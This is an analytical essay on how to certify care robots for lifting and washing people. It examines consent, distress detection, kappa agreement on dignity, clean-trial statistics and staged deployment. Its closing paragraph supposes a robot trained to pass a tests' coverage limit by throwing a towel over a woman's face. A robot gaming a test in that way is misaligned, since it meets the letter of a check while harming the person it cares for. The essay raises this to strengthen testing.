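| Requirement | What the robot must do | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Respond within 0.2 seconds if the force is more than 15% off plan, and stop if an unexpected force exceeds 50 newtons | 20 transfers |
| Falls | Start supporting the person within 0.15 seconds if they tilt more than 8° from the planned path | 15 simulated events, with no misses |
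| Distress | Pause within 0.5 seconds of a verbal or non-verbal sign of distress, and detect at least 95% of test signs | 30 staged scenes |
| Position | Finish within 5 centimetres and 5° of the target | 20 transfers |
| Consent | Get a clear signal before starting and before each new phase, or halt and call a human | 25 interactions |
| Dignity | Not certified, so a human supervises it | None |

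The robot has to pass all five requirements to get the certificate. In one example, it does well on everything except fall detection and isn't certified. Requiring a pass on all five is a large improvement on the bathing competition, where speed can make up for pressing too hard, and on reward functions that let progress on the task outweigh discomfort.

Asking for consent at every phase gives the person several chances to change her mind. But if she refuses in the middle of a lift, the robot needs to put her down, not halt. A tester should therefore check where she ends up after a refusal as well as whether the robot stopped. With six phases and two transfers a day, she would also have to answer twelve times a day, and she may prefer to agree once and have the robot announce each phase.

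A more basic flaw is that the distress requirement sets no limit on false alarms, although Eide and Holt do limit unnecessary stops caused by noise in the force sensor. A robot that paused every half second would count as detecting every sign of distress but be useless for a transfer. The test needs to include ordinary transfers as well as staged distress, and to limit false alarms.

The certificate covers only people who weigh between 40 and 120 kilograms, and it excludes anyone with acute pain, unstable vital signs or a cognitive condition that prevents them from consenting. These limits are appropriate because results from people who can answer a question are weak evidence about people who can't. But many care home residents have dementia, and staff at a home with one robot will be tempted to use it for every resident. Excluding residents with dementia altogether would also deny them any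 benefit, including those who can't give valid consent but can clearly refuse by pushing the robot's arm away.

Eide and Holt derived their general list of robot abilities by reviewing accidents, comparing the results with regulations and checking that each ability was distinct. They have not yet published the collection of accidents. None of these steps involved asking care recipients what a robot must get right.

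### When raters disagree about dignity

Eide and Holt leave dignity out of the certificate because raters may not agree on it. They measure agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Small disagreements on a scale, such as 3 against 4, lower kappa less than large ones. In their example, two raters reach a kappa of 0.58 (95 percent confidence interval 0.41 to 0.75), but the proposal requires the lower end of the interval to be at least 0.80.

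This figure may be hypothetical. Eide and Holt introduce it with the word "suppose", but in their list of limitations they attribute the paper's kappa values to a pilot study. If there was a pilot, they don't report how many transfers the raters judged. The figure therefore illustrates their method but isn't evidence of how well people agree about dignity.

For a simple yes-or-no judgement, the formula is

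$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the raters agree and $p_e$ is the share in which they would agree by chance. Suppose two raters watch 100 transfers and each finds a dignity failure in 20. They would agree by chance in 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, or 68 percent, of cases. If they agree in 86, kappa is (0.86 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.56, which is close to the figure in the example. The raters would agree on only 13 of the 20 failures each found.

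Kappa can also be misleading when failures are rare. If two raters each find two failures in 100 transfers, and only one of those failures is the same, they agree on 98 transfers but kappa is only 0.49. Eide and Holt therefore recommend publishing the raw agreement tables and a second measure, which is good advice for any test of this kind.

When agreement between raters is too low, their rule moves the requirement from certification to supervision. For dignity, the robot's operator has to write a policy, set standards for staff behaviour, have a person monitor dignity during every transfer, and provide a way to report concerns. This is better than ignoring dignity, but the supervisor has to make a judgement that two trained raters couldn't agree on, and with only one supervisor in the room, nobody will notice the disagreement.

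Distress detection could also work better in staged scenes than in real care. The person acting a scene knows what each signal was supposed to mean, so testers can check the robot's interpretation, but they have no such reference for real groans. Even the trained observers in the bathing study by Gozalo and colleagues often disagreed about calls for help and protests.

Eide and Holt set a lower threshold for consent (0.70) than for distress (0.80) because they think a missed consent signal is less likely to cause immediate physical harm. That is debatable in a transfer, where a person who has refused may struggle.

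Testers could often raise agreement between raters by asking about specific, observable events. Raters asked "Did the robot preserve her dignity?" may each apply a personal idea of dignity, but two people can use a clock to check the answer to "Was her chest uncovered for more than ten seconds while the robot was washing her feet?"

### How many clean trials are enough?

Twenty transfers without a failure sound reassuring but prove little. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is the one that would produce such a clean run 5 percent of the time:

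$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a robot completes 20 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 13.9 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The rule of three, which approximates this limit as 3/n for n trials, gives 15 percent. In a home with 20 transfers a day, a failure rate of 13.9 percent would mean almost three failures a day.

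| Clean trials | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

Eide and Holt acknowledge this, calling the 20 force trials a minimum for a pilot and asking operators to keep collecting evidence after deployment. Still, checking their limits would take more data than they require. They allow fewer than one unnecessary force stop per 100 transfers, but showing that a robot meets this limit would take about 300 transfers without such a stop. A robot can also pass after missing one of the 30 distress scenes, though its true miss rate could then plausibly be about 15 percent.

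If a single transfer goes wrong, the developer needs about 4,700 trials in total, instead of 3,000, to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Even a robot that fails on average once in 10,000 transfers has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 3,000.

The formula assumes that each trial gives independent information, and repeated transfers of the same person don't. If a robot lifts one manikin 3,000 times, the developer learns a lot about that manikin. With 30 people who each do 100 transfers, the failures may cluster in the two whose shoulders the robot handles badly. A standard correction divides the number of trials by

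$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where m is the number of trials per person and ρ measures how similar one person's results are to each other, from 0 to 1. With m = 100 and a modest ρ of 0.05, the divisor is 5.95, so 3,000 transfers count as about 500. The plausible failure rate is then around 0.6 percent, six times as high. It is better to recruit more people than to repeat the same transfers.

The acceptable failure rate depends on the type of failure. Few people would tolerate a robot that drops someone once in 1,000 transfers, since a home with 20 transfers a day would have a fall about every seven weeks. A late announcement at the same rate would hardly matter.

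### A test plan

A panel should agree on the pass marks before anyone tests the robot. At least half its members should be people who have help with transfers, toileting or washing, and the rest should be caregivers, a clinician and an engineer. The panel decides, for example, how long the robot may leave someone uncovered and how many false alarms are tolerable. It must not see any results before setting these limits, because if the developer already knows that the robot leaves people uncovered for 40 seconds, a limit of 45 will start to look reasonable. As in CRAB-H, the robot has to meet every mark.

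In the consent test, participants deliberately refuse at moments the robot can't predict. They could say "stop" or "not yet", push the robot, groan, or stay silent when it asks a question. Testing each of these five signals ten times in each of six phases of a transfer takes 300 trials. If the robot responds safely in all of them, its true failure rate for these signals and these people is probably below 1 percent. Another 300 transfers without a refusal would measure false alarms, and these should include coughs, spasms and somebody shouting "stop" on television.

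Trained actors can do most of these trials over a padded surface, using signals that care recipients have taught them. A smaller group of care recipients then repeats some of the trials, starting with phases in which the robot isn't carrying weight. Everybody has a separate code word that ends the test, so no one mistakes a real refusal for a staged one.

Researchers have staged failures with healthcare robots, though not in intimate care. In *RFM-HRI*, Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026) recorded 41 participants in a laboratory and a hospital as they looked for items using a robotic version of the trolley that holds emergency supplies in hospitals. A hidden operator made the robot misunderstand them, answer at the wrong time or direct them badly. As the failures continued, the participants became less confused and more frustrated. A consent test should therefore have the robot ignore or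 misunderstand several signals in a row, because a person's refusal may look quite different after the robot has missed several earlier ones.

Tests should include people with one-sided weakness, stiff joints, spasms, fragile skin, and high or low body weight. Some tests should be done at night, on wet skin, or without the person's hearing aids. Developers should publish results for each group, since a robot can have good average results and still regularly hurt people with stiff shoulders.

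To test dignity, two raters independently score each session against the list of observable failures, such as needless exposure, movement without warning and leaving someone wet. The care recipient tells them before the session what she wants. Afterwards, she adds anything they missed, and her additions count too.

Care recipients and caregivers should also give separate overall verdicts. Suppose caregivers approve 18 of 20 washes and care recipients approve 12. Pooling the answers gives an approval rate of 75 percent. It would be better to report that both approved 11 washes, only the caregiver approved seven, only the care recipient approved one, and neither approved the last. The seven washes that only the caregiver approved deserve the closest look. Someone independent of the home should collect care recipients' answers, so that they don't have to criticise the robot in front of the people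 who look after them.

After the laboratory tests, the robot goes into use in stages. The table assumes ten homes, each with 20 transfers a day, and counts drops, injuries and ignored refusals as failures.

| Stage | Where the caregiver is | Clean transfers needed | Failure rate ruled out | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the bedside, ready to take hold | 300 | 1 in 100 | 2 days |
| 2 | In the room | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 15 days |
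| 3 | Within call | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 150 days |

These times are minimums, because many of the transfers will involve the same residents. After a failure, the robot cannot move to the next stage until somebody has found the cause. A new version of the policy has to repeat at least part of the sequence, because transfers the old version completed without a failure are weak evidence about the new one.

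Homes should report injuries, near misses and caregiver interventions to an outside body. Residents and their advocates should be able to report directly, because staff may not regard it as an incident when the robot ignores a resident's "not yet". The outside body should publish rates per 1,000 transfers, since raw counts would make the homes that use the robot most look the worst.

Testing should include people who can't consent only after the robot has done well with people who can, and only if the study meets the legal conditions for including them. A caregiver who knows the person well should stay beside them throughout, and the session should end at any sign of dissent. The robot needs separate test results for this group before a care home can use it with them.

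### Costs and ethical objections

The supervised stages are less expensive than they sound. At ten minutes each, 3,000 transfers take 500 hours of a caregiver's time, or €15,000 at an assumed €30 an hour, and some of those caregivers would have been doing the transfer anyway. Recruiting disabled participants, paying them properly and hiring independent raters will cost more. For small companies that may object that they can't afford all this, a shared test centre could spread the costs over several manufacturers. It would also make their results comparable.

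Staging refusals with disabled people could frighten them, and a robot that ignores a staged refusal may hurt them as badly as one that ignores a real one. Actors should therefore do most of the trials, and care recipients should start with phases in which the robot can simply back away. Some risk remains, but if nobody stages a refusal, the first one the robot encounters will be a resident's real refusal, perhaps at night with no caregiver in the room.

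Testing also delays machines that some people badly want. A man who waits an hour every night for help with the toilet may reasonably prefer an imperfect robot now to a well-tested one in three years. Adults who understand the risk should be able to join the early stages of testing, and the panel should compare the robot with the care people get now rather than with perfect care. But one person's willingness to take the risk doesn't justify using the robot on someone with dementia who never agreed to it.

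Developers will also train their robots to pass these tests. A robot that has learned to cover people within ten seconds may throw a towel over a woman's face to meet the limit. Testers can keep some scenarios secret and change them from year to year. They should also keep asking care recipients an open question after each session, so that people can report problems that aren't on the checklist.
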